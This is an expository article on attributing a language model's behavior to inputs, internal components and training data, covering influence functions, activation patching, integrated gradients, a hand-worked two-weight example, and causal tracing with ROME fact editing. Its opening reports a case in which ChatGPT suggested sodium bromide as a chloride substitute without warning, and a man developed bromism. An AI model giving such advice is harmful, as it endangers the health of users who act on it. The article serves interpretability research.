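# Tracing a Model's Behavior from Training Examples through Internal Components to Outputs

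## Three ways to attribute a behavior, and what would join them

In machine learning, attribution means assigning credit for a trained model's behavior to its causes. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers and gives every possible next token a probability. Training sets the model's weights, which are the constants in this computation. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every prompt. An output therefore depends on the prompt, the computation inside the network and the training examples that shaped the weights.

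A model's behavior can be attributed to its input, its internal components, or its training data, and each has its own family of methods. Input attribution scores parts of the input, such as tokens or image patches, by how much each contributes to an output. Component attribution does the same for internal parts of the model. Training-data attribution scores training examples by how much each changed a chosen behavior of the trained model. An audit trail would join the three by linking training examples to components and components to an output, with every link stated and testable.

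In a medical case from 2025, the behavior to explain is ChatGPT suggesting bromide as a replacement for chloride. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, and ended up in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. He had bromism, a syndrome caused by chronic overexposure to bromide. When his doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 the chloride question, it also suggested bromide and gave no health warning, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* (2025). Illingworth tried the man's question on four newer chatbots in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (2026), and none repeated the mistake.

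Suppose a model with public weights and public training data gave the same bad answer. Input attribution might put most of the score on "chloride" and "replace" and almost none on "diet", a sign that the model had handled a question about food as one about chemistry. Component attribution might single out a few neurons in the middle layers. Training-data attribution would return a ranked list of documents: chemistry exercises, perhaps, or something like *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note of 1871 that recommends the compound for epilepsy, compares its taste to common salt and suggests mixing it with food. (There is no evidence that any chatbot trained on that note.)

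Nobody can do any of this for the man's own conversation, because attribution has to start from a specific output. The Jerusalem Post reported that his doctors had no chat log and could never know exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

### The behavior measure

It also has to start from a number that represents the behavior under study, called the behavior measure φ. In the salt example, φ could be the log-probability of the token "bromide" after the question. The model computes φ from its weights θ and the prompt x, so we can write it as φ(θ, x).

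The choice of φ can change the result. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare the usual options and consider the logit difference the most reliable. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of one answer minus the score of another, say "bromide" minus "potassium". Subtracting cancels any effect that raises both scores equally. Probabilities are less reliable because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can also mislead, because a change that simply damages the model can lower the wrong answer's score and so look like an improvement on the right one.

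For long free-form answers, researchers often have a second model grade the text and use the grade as φ. A grade on sampled text has no convenient gradient, so gradient-based methods need a stand-in, such as the log-probability of one fixed harmful answer. One link of a trail may then explain the grade while another explains the stand-in.

φ need not be an output at all. Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest internal quantities, such as the activation of a key neuron. With a measure like that, one can look for the training examples that strengthened a component instead of those that strengthened an answer.

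### Influence functions: varying the training data

The most direct way to score a training example is to leave it out, train again and see how φ changes. Doing this for every example in a large dataset is hopeless. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from statistics into deep learning. Instead of removing an example z, they give it a small extra weight ε in the training objective:

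θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

N is the number of training examples, and L(zᵢ, θ) is the loss, a measure of the model's error on example zᵢ. Setting ε = 0 gives back the ordinary trained weights. The influence of z on φ is the rate at which φ changes as ε moves away from zero:

I(z) = dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, the direction of weight change that increases that loss fastest. Giving z more weight in training moves the model's weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks movement in sharply curved directions, where moving would worsen the fit to the other examples, and enlarges it in flat ones. ∇φ(θ) measures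 how φ responds to a small movement of the weights. The product is a single score for each training example z, and a positive score means that giving z more weight raises φ. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted effect of removal is −I(z)/N.

Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest influence on one test image, retrained the model without each one in turn, and found that the changes in loss closely matched the predictions. The Hessian was essential. When they left it out in a task of telling 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image looked helpful, although many were harmful.

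Large networks break the assumptions behind this. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and many settings of the weights fit equally well, so H may have no inverse. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replace H with G + λI, where G is an approximation to the Hessian with no negative curvature and the damping term λ adds a little curvature in every direction. The score then estimates something different, namely what would happen if the finished model were nudged toward fitting z, with a penalty on changes to its weights or its other outputs. Retraining from scratch could go quite differently, so Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss important events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

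The other obstacle is the size of G, which has a row and a column for every weight. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights, so its share of G would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the computation feasible by ignoring interactions between layers and building each layer's share of G from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For the layer above, these matrices have about 17 million and 268 million entries. EK-FAC then re-estimates, from data, how much the gradients vary along each of the axes these matrices define. After that, adding λ and inverting take little computation. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

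The method is still in use. *SocialHarmBench* (2025) applies it to trace harmful completions to training data, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses it while describing the standard influence function as "inherently a local reweighting analysis". Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models and left fine-tuning, further training on smaller, more specialized data, for later work. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) covers both stages, tracing a fine-tuned model's output back to pretraining text. Its case study uses dolly-v2-3b, partly because the datasets and model versions from both stages are available, which is rare.

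An influence score remains a prediction until someone runs a retraining test, which means removing or repeating the examples the method selected, training again, and checking whether φ changes as predicted. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compares three ways of choosing the examples to remove: influence functions, TracIn (a gradient method that takes less compute), and random selection. It averages each result over five retraining runs with the data in different orders, because the order alone can change the trained model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that repeating an EK-FAC computation with the same settings also sometimes gives different scores.

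### Ablation and patching: varying the activations

Current language models are transformers. Their attention heads move information from one token position to another, and their MLP layers, which consist of neurons, transform it at each position. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. A component can be anything from a single neuron to a whole layer.

The crudest test is ablation. A researcher switches a component off, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset, and measures φ. If φ drops, the component mattered, but it is hard to tell what it contributed. For example, completing "The Colosseum is in" may require both a head that tracks the language of the text and a head that retrieves a monument's location.

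Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces the activation with one from a similar prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, lays it out as two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The model answers "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. Measure how far the output moves toward "Paris".

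Repeating the third run across layers and positions shows where the relevant information is, but only the information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the language of the prompt instead of the landmark. In the salt example, pairing a question about soup with one about a hot tub (where sodium bromide has a legitimate use) would find whatever separates food from water treatment, but miss any chemistry that both questions share.

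The direction of the patch also matters. Denoising copies an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, to show how the two can disagree. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the pair into "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" corrupted. Noising can also understate a component's importance when another component can do the same job. Some models have backup heads that compensate when a researcher disables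 the main one, making up about 70% of the lost effect in one case.

Neither kind of patch shows how a component's effect reaches the output. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may act directly while B amplifies the signal. Path patching distinguishes these cases by letting the change in A reach only one chosen recipient.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so recent work often uses other units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Each direction is called an SAE feature and often has a human-readable label based on the texts that activate it. A concept direction is any direction in activation space that stands for a trait or idea. It may come from an SAE, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations), or the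 difference between activations on contrasting prompts.

Steering means adding or subtracting such a direction while the model runs. If adding a "chemistry" direction makes a model recommend bromide, the direction can produce that answer, but finding out whether it produced the original answer requires removing it from the original run.

### Integrated gradients: varying the input

One could score the words of a prompt by deleting them one at a time. Using gradients takes less computation, but a plain gradient can give badly wrong scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so its gradient is zero and x gets no credit, even though the output depends only on x.

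Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image or, for text, an embedding of zeros (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token). It moves in a straight line from baseline to input and averages the gradient on the way. The score of input coordinate i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂φ(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and x gets a score of 1, the whole change in the output. This holds generally: the scores add up to the difference between φ at the input and φ at the baseline, a property called completeness. A token's score is the sum over the coordinates of its embedding. In practice 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

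Attribution methods can divide credit differently even when their attributions add up correctly. For a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley–Shubik method from economics gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective", but argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its class to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplies new sets of axioms that do uniquely identify integrated gradients.

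Patching and integrated gradients both work on one finished network. Patching keeps the weights and prompt fixed and changes an activation partway through the computation, while integrated gradients keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. Training-data attribution keeps the prompt fixed and changes the weights, so it compares the finished network with a slightly different one. An attention head that retrieves a fact in the finished network might do less, or something else, in the other network, so a component score from the finished network does not automatically apply to the comparison.

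### A shared set of techniques

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the three kinds of attribution share techniques and differ mainly in perspective. Each kind includes methods that perturb something and observe the output, methods that use gradients, and methods that fit a linear model to the results of many perturbations.

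| Attribution | Perturbation | Gradient | Linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Occlusion: cover part of an image and rerun | Integrated gradients | LIME: fit a linear model to outputs on altered copies of one input |
| Training data | Leave-one-out: drop an example and retrain | Influence functions, TracIn | Datamodels: fit a linear model to outputs of models trained on many subsets |
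| Components | Activation patching | Attribution patching: estimate the effect of a patch from a gradient | COAR: predict the effect of ablating several components by adding their scores |

Zhang and colleagues treat the empty cells in their fuller version of this classification as research proposals. For instance, influence functions rely heavily on second derivatives, which component attribution methods do not yet use. The case for unity is strongest for input attribution, where eight well-known methods, including integrated gradients, all amount to fitting a linear model around one input and differ only in their choice of neighborhood and loss. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that something similar may hold for training data and components. The difficulties that all three kinds of attribution share are easier to document: heavy computation, results that vary with the random seed, and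 the lack of a ground truth to check against.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss opposing views. One is that the three fields have done well separately and will continue to, since a method that values training data is most usefully compared with other ways of selecting data, and a method that ranks components with other ways of pruning a network. They accept that such comparisons are easier within a field, but answer that a common view still suggests new methods. Others may object that the three categories are incomplete. The categories do leave out sparse autoencoders, which learn new components instead of scoring existing ones, and some methods that value data by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues reply that the categories cover most representative methods.

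Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) raise a deeper difficulty, which is that different research communities mean different things by attribution. Zhang and colleagues count this as agreement with their own position, which seems to overstate the agreement. If a document's score and a neuron's score mean different things, computing them with the same technique will not make them comparable. Zhang and colleagues themselves leave open when the types of attribution support or contradict one another. In their example, input attribution gives no sign that a model relies on sensitive features, while component attribution finds neurons that encode biased patterns.

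### From three lists to one trail

A researcher could have a list of words, a list of neurons and a list of documents for the bromide answer, each correct by its own standard, and still not know whether the documents were related to the neurons.

Researchers have wanted to connect these kinds of attribution since at least 2023, when Anthropic published *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a post that accompanied the work of Grosse and colleagues. The post contrasts bottom-up research, which studies individual units and small circuits, with top-down research, which works down from observable behavior. "Eventually, the two approaches should meet in the middle," Anthropic wrote. Influence functions can divide a document's influence among layers and tokens, and the company hoped to build on this to find which neurons and circuits are responsible for a given pattern of generalization.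 But the method was not yet suited to that goal. It covered only the weights of MLP layers, not attention heads, and the researchers expected it to miss the formation of complex circuits.

A chain that deserves the name of audit trail has to meet three demands.

Each link needs to be tested by intervention: retraining for the link from data to model, ablation or patching for the link from component to output, and rerunning the model with a reworded prompt for the prompt's effect. A high influence score, or an SAE feature that is active whenever the behavior occurs, is a reason to run the corresponding test but cannot replace it.

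The component at the end of one link must be the same component at the start of the next. This is easy to get wrong when the links come from different tools. For example, an influence score for a whole layer does not identify a specific head in that layer. A probe direction and an SAE direction may also differ even if both are labeled "medical advice".

The effect of the data on the behavior must also pass through that component. Suppose that removing a set of documents weakens a neuron and lowers φ. Both tests have succeeded, but the documents may have changed the answer by another route and affected the neuron only as a side effect. To check, one can train one model with the documents and one without, then run the first while replacing the neuron's activation with its value from the second. If φ falls to the second model's level, the neuron carries the effect. If φ hardly changes, either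 the effect takes another route or a backup component has compensated. The swap assumes that the neuron has the same role in both models, which is plausible if both start from the same checkpoint and doubtful if each trains from scratch.

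## A two-parameter model in which every attribution can be computed by hand

A model with two weights and three training examples is small enough to retrain on paper, so we can check each kind of attribution against the true answer. The model takes two numbers and returns

f(x) = a·x₁ + b·x₂

and its training examples are

- A: x = (1, 0), target 1
- B: x = (0, 1), target 1
- C: x = (1, 1), target 4

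No choice of a and b fits all three, since A requires a = 1, B requires b = 1 and C requires a + b = 4. Least squares finds a compromise by minimizing half the summed squared error:

½[(a − 1)² + (b − 1)² + (a + b − 4)²]

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2a + b = 5 and a + 2b = 5, so a = b = 5/3. The fitted output is 2/3 too high on A and B and 2/3 too low on C.

The model's two components are a and b, and φ = 5/3 is its output at the test input (1, 0). Ablating a reduces φ to 0, while ablating b changes nothing. Integrated gradients, with (0, 0) as the baseline, gives x₁ a score of 5/3 and x₂ a score of 0. Component attribution therefore gives all the credit to a, and input attribution gives it all to x₁, which is correct for the trained model.

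### Removing each example

Retraining is easy here because the model can fit any two of the examples exactly. Removing A gives a = 3 and b = 1, removing B gives a = 1 and b = 3, and removing C gives a = b = 1. Removing A therefore changes the output at (1, 0) from 5/3 to 3, while removing either B or C changes it to 1.

The influence function estimates the effect of removing an example z as

Δφ ≈ ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

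The estimate has no factor of 1/N because the training loss here is a sum instead of an average. A positive value now means that φ rises when the example is removed. The curvature matrix H is [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and its inverse is ⅓[[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. For B, the loss gradient is (0, 2/3), so the estimated change in the weights is (−2/9, 4/9). Only the first entry affects φ at the input (1, 0), so the estimated change in φ is −2/9, or about −0.222.

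A version that needs less computation restricts the calculation to component a. It keeps only the part of each gradient that belongs to a and divides by a's own curvature, which is 2.

| Example removed | Influence restricted to a | Influence with full curvature | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.333 | +0.444 | +1.333 |
| B | 0 | −0.222 | −0.667 |
| C | −0.333 | −0.222 | −0.667 |

Restricted influence assigns B no effect, although removing B lowers the output by 0.667. Full influence gives the correct signs and ratios, but each estimate is a third of the true value.

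### Why restricted influence misses B

B's input has x₁ = 0, so a does not affect the model's output on B, and B's gradient has no component along a. B still affects a during training, through b. A and C alone give the condition that determines a, 2a + b = 5, under which a falls by half of any rise in b. With B in the data, b stays well below 3, the value at which the model could fit A and C exactly, and a larger a makes up part of the shortfall on C. Without B, b rises by 4/3 and a falls by 2/3.

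The off-diagonal 1 in the curvature matrix represents this dependence and comes entirely from C, the only example that uses both weights. Restricted influence discards that entry, as does any estimate that treats a and b as separate blocks.

Restricted influence describes what happens when only one component can learn, unlike in ordinary training. Suppose we freeze b at 5/3 and retrain only a. Removing A then raises a by 2/3, removing C lowers it by 2/3, and removing B leaves it unchanged. The restricted scores are exactly half of these changes.

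Restriction is common in large models because it saves computation. EK-FAC treats each layer separately, and Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, compute influence on the weights of single attention heads. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, note that researchers often use only some of a language model's layers, with little agreement on which. The two added noise to training sets, removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores and retrained. Scores from middle attention layers were better for choosing which examples to remove than scores from the embedding layer, which earlier work had recommended. This helps with cleaning data, but the layer whose scores find bad examples is not necessarily the layer through which those examples harm the model.

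How much the missing entries matter depends on how similarly two blocks affect the model's outputs. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured this on small networks that classify handwritten digits, with about 5,000 retrainings per setting. They simplified the exact Hessian step by step until they reached K-FAC, a cruder relative of EK-FAC, and checked at each step how well the scores predicted the results of retraining. In a network of depth 8, dropping the curvature between layers caused 13% of the total loss in the scores' accuracy after 10 passes through the data and 47% after 1,000, although the methods differed less in accuracy by then. The coupling between layers also grew strongly with depth.

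The error may be smaller in language models. Hong and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the off-diagonal blocks become relatively small as the number of possible outputs grows, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens. But the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialization. We can't conclude from it, or from the digit classifiers, how large the error is in a trained transformer.

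### The missing factor of three

The full estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of the loss with the example still included. Without B, the curvature matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], whose inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. Multiplying this inverse by the same gradient, (0, 2/3), gives (−2/3, 4/3), the change that retraining produces. This calculation, called a Newton step, is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

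Statisticians have known a shortcut for least squares since the 1970s. The true effect of removing an example is the influence estimate multiplied by 1/(1 − h), as *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains. Here h = xᵀH⁻¹x is the example's leverage, which is how far the model's output on the example moves when its target moves by one unit. All three examples have a leverage of 2/3, so each estimate is too small by a factor of 3.

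An observation by Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, makes the factor easier to understand. To first order, deleting an example has the same effect as moving its target onto the model's current output. For A, that means changing the target from 1 to 5/3. Refitting then raises a by 4/9, which is the influence estimate. But A is still in the data, and its new target of 5/3 is below the new output of 19/9, so it continues to hold the output down. Moving the target again, to 19/9, raises a by another 8/27, and each further round adds two thirds as much as the one before:

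4/9 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 4/9 × 3 = 4/3

The influence function stops after the first round.

The same observation implies that influence is zero for any example the model already fits exactly. If C's target were 2, the model would fit everything with a = b = 1, and removing any single example would change nothing. But an example's content can matter even when its removal score is zero, since raising A's target by 1 would still raise φ by 2/3.

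In least squares, the leverages add up to the number of weights, so with two weights and three examples they average 2/3. With a thousand examples they would average 0.002, and the correction would hardly matter. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found the same pattern in logistic regression on images, text and audio. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect of removing data when the number of weights was comparable to or larger than the number of examples. In one task, telling dogs from fish with 2,048 weights and 1,800 images, influence functions became accurate only with a strong penalty on large weights. Rubinstein and Hopkins propose replacing each influence score with the Newton step for that example, which tracked retraining much more closely.

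A uniform factor of 3 does not change a ranking, but unequal leverages can. Hu and colleagues construct a regression in which removing the example with the highest influence score changes the prediction less than removing another example does, because the other example has higher leverage.

The effects of removing single examples need not add up to the effect of removing them together, even if each is exactly right. Suppose the training set contains two copies of A. The fit is now a = 7/5 and b = 9/5. Removing either copy raises the output at (1, 0) by 0.267, but removing both raises it by 1.6, six times as much, because a single remaining copy preserves most of the pair's effect. Web text is full of near-duplicates, so a document may look unimportant only because there are others like it.

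### Splitting an effect between components

At the test input (1, 0), only a contributes to the output. At (1, 1), both components contribute, and φ = a + b = 10/3. Removing B changes a from 5/3 to 1 and b from 5/3 to 3, so the output rises by 2/3 to 4. The change in a contributes −2/3 and the change in b contributes +4/3. Removing A also raises the output by 2/3, but a contributes +4/3 and b contributes −2/3, so two examples can have the same effect on an output through different changes in the components.

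For a general model, divide the weights θ into blocks θ₁, θ₂ and so on, one for each component. If removing an example changes block k by Δθₖ, then to first order

Δφ ≈ Σₖ ∇ₖφᵀ Δθₖ

where ∇ₖφ is the gradient of φ with respect to block k. Each term is the share of the effect that one component carries. The influence function estimates the change in the block as

Δθₖ ≈ Σⱼ (H⁻¹)ₖⱼ ∇ⱼL(z)

The second sum runs over all the blocks because an example that acts on block j can also shift block k. Restricted influence keeps only the j = k term, and in that term it inverts the block's own curvature instead of taking the block from the full inverse. A therefore scores 0.333 in the table's restricted column and 0.444 in the full one.

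Dropping the other terms can give the wrong split between a and b even when the total looks reasonable. For B at (1, 1), a block-by-block estimate assigns 0 to a and +0.333 to b, for a total of +0.333. Full influence assigns −0.222 to a and +0.444 to b, for a total of +0.222. The block-by-block total happens to be closer to the true +0.667, but it misses a's negative contribution.

Vitel and Chhabra treat cancellation between layers as a problem, because a sum or average can hide large contributions of opposite sign. They combine the layers by ranking or voting instead, which often worked better for filtering noisy data. Signed shares are more useful for an audit trail, since they show the size and direction of each layer's contribution and still add up to a change in the output that a retraining test can check.

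### Why ablation gives a different answer

Ablating either a or b at (1, 1) lowers the output by 5/3, so by that measure the two components are equally important and both raise the output. But the split of B's effect gives them unequal shares with opposite signs.

Ablation changes one component of the finished model and holds everything else fixed (Li and Janson, 2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability*). The split compares the finished model with the one that training would have produced without B. A component can be essential to an output without having learned anything from a given example. The reverse happens at (1, 0), where ablating b has no effect, yet B influences the output only because b responds to B during training.

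An ablation score also depends on the replacement value. Replacing a's contribution with its average over the training inputs, instead of with zero, lowers the output at (1, 1) by only 5/9. Li and Janson found large differences between replacement values in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. When they replaced each component's output with the constant that did the least damage, the damage for the median component was 11% of that from setting its output to zero.

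The split doesn't require choosing a replacement value, because that value comes from the other trained model. Putting a = 1 from the model trained without B into the original model changes the output at (1, 1) by −2/3, and putting in b = 3 changes it by +4/3. In this linear model, swapping components between the two trained models recovers the split exactly.

### What nonlinear networks add

Weights in successive layers multiply one another. A two-layer network with one weight per layer and no other operations computes a·b·x, which is a·b at x = 1. Suppose removing an example changed a from 5/3 to 1 and b from 5/3 to 3, as before. The output would rise by 2/9, from 25/9 to 3. The first-order formula predicts a rise of 10/9 because it omits the product of the two changes, −8/9, which can't be attributed to either weight alone.

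Swapping no longer gives a unique split either, because the shares depend on the order. The share of a is −10/9 if we swap a first and −2 if we swap b first. The shares of a and b add up to 2/9 in both cases.

One remedy is to follow the weights from one model to the other in small steps and add up the first-order shares, much as integrated gradients does for inputs. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) used this method in *LCA* to divide the fall in a network's training loss among its weights. A single gradient per training step was often too inaccurate, so they combined gradients from the start, middle and end of each step, and took smaller steps where necessary, until the accumulated error was below 1%. In the two-layer example, a straight path gives −14/9 to a and +16/9 to b. These shares depend on the path, although their total does not, so a split must state the path used.

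In the linear model, a's contribution a·x₁ can change only if a changes. In a deeper model, an attention head may behave differently because an earlier layer now sends it different inputs, even if the head's own weights have stayed the same. Splitting by parameter block attributes that effect to the earlier layer, whereas swapping activations attributes it to the head. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out such upstream effects. They argue that adding them up along the whole path would create another problem, because the total would no longer distinguish data that shaped the head from data that shaped the components feeding it.

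## A recalled fact: where it is stored and which documents taught it

In the two-weight model, retraining showed exactly how much of each example's effect went through a and how much went through b. We can't check this exactly in a large language model, but there is evidence for one simple behavior, completing a factual sentence, such as adding "Seattle" to "The Space Needle is in downtown". Some researchers have looked for the part of the model that stores the fact, and others have looked for the documents that taught it.

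### Causal tracing: restoring a lost answer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that damages the subject of a sentence and then looks for activations that bring the answer back. It takes three runs:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every activation.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle") and run the prompt again. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
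3. Keep the noise, but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that activation's indirect effect:

IE = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of them. A second group of strong effects appeared later in the sentence, at the final token in the last layers. This is expected, because the model computes its prediction from the activations there.

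At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. But restoring a low-layer activation might help only by changing the outputs of the MLP layers above it. To test this, Meng and colleagues held that token's MLP outputs at their noisy values and repeated the restorations. Low-layer activations then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern.

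"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and add remembered properties of it to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers then copies those properties to the end of the sentence. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact.

The experiment supports the first part of this claim better than the last. Causal tracing is a denoising test, so it shows which activations are sufficient to restore an answer. An activation at layer 15 contains whatever the first 15 layers added to it, so restoring it doesn't show which layer's weights supplied the fact.

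Studies of newer models find the same general location. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the same early MLP site in all four models it examines. Two of them, LLaDA and Dream, fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, and their recall is more spread out. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the tracing on Gemma-2-2B and selects layers 3–10 for editing.

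The exact layer is much less stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) located the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three wordings the question used. The layer also varies with the kind of knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, formulas and descriptions of rules peak at layers 2–4, while specific instances peak at layers 13–15. Further training can also move the peak. *Moir* (2026) reports that it shifts from layer 8 to layer 14 when Qwen3-8B is instruction-tuned. An average over 1,000 facts hides this variation, but anyone building an audit trail for a single answer has to account for it.

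### ROME: writing a new fact into one layer

If a middle MLP layer holds the fact, changing that layer's weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), to test this. An MLP layer multiplies its input by two matrices in turn, with a nonlinear step between them. ROME treats the second matrix, W, as a lookup table: a vector k (the key) goes in and Wk (the value) comes out. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

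1. Find the key k\*. Run short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the vectors that reach W at the last token.
2. Find the value v\*. Search for an output of the layer that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k\* returns v\*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

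Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value we want and the one the layer returns now. C = KKᵀ summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Its inverse shifts the change toward directions that are rare in those keys.

For example, let W be the single row (1, 2), and let the layer's existing keys be 100 copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1). W currently maps the new key (1, 1) to 3, and we want to change that to 5. C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so the formula gives a new row of about (1.02, 3.98), which maps the new key to 5. The output for the common key (1, 0) barely changes, from 1 to about 1.02, while the output for the rare key (0, 1) rises from 2 to about 3.98.

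Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. In GPT-2 XL, the edit made the false answer more probable than the true one in essentially all of 7,500 tests, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the correct answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the facts equally well, but the correct answer remained more probable for only 40.4% of similar subjects. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but its text about the physicist Robert Millikan still described him as an astronomer.

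Meng and colleagues then tried the edit at different tokens and layers. On average, it worked best at the subject's last token. It carried over best to rephrased prompts when made around layer 18, close to the site that causal tracing had found. They took this as confirmation of where the model stores facts.

### Is the traced layer the best one to edit?

An average can hide the comparison that matters. If GPT-J stores one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, editing should work best at layer 5 for the first and at layer 17 for the second. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers, and compared the success of the edit with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. Their measure of success was

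rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability all the way to 1.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default layer for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

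Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. The poor score at the last layer probably accounts for most of the 94.7%. But a ceiling effect can't explain everything Hase and colleagues found, because they got the same result with paraphrased prompts, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL and a different way of locating facts.

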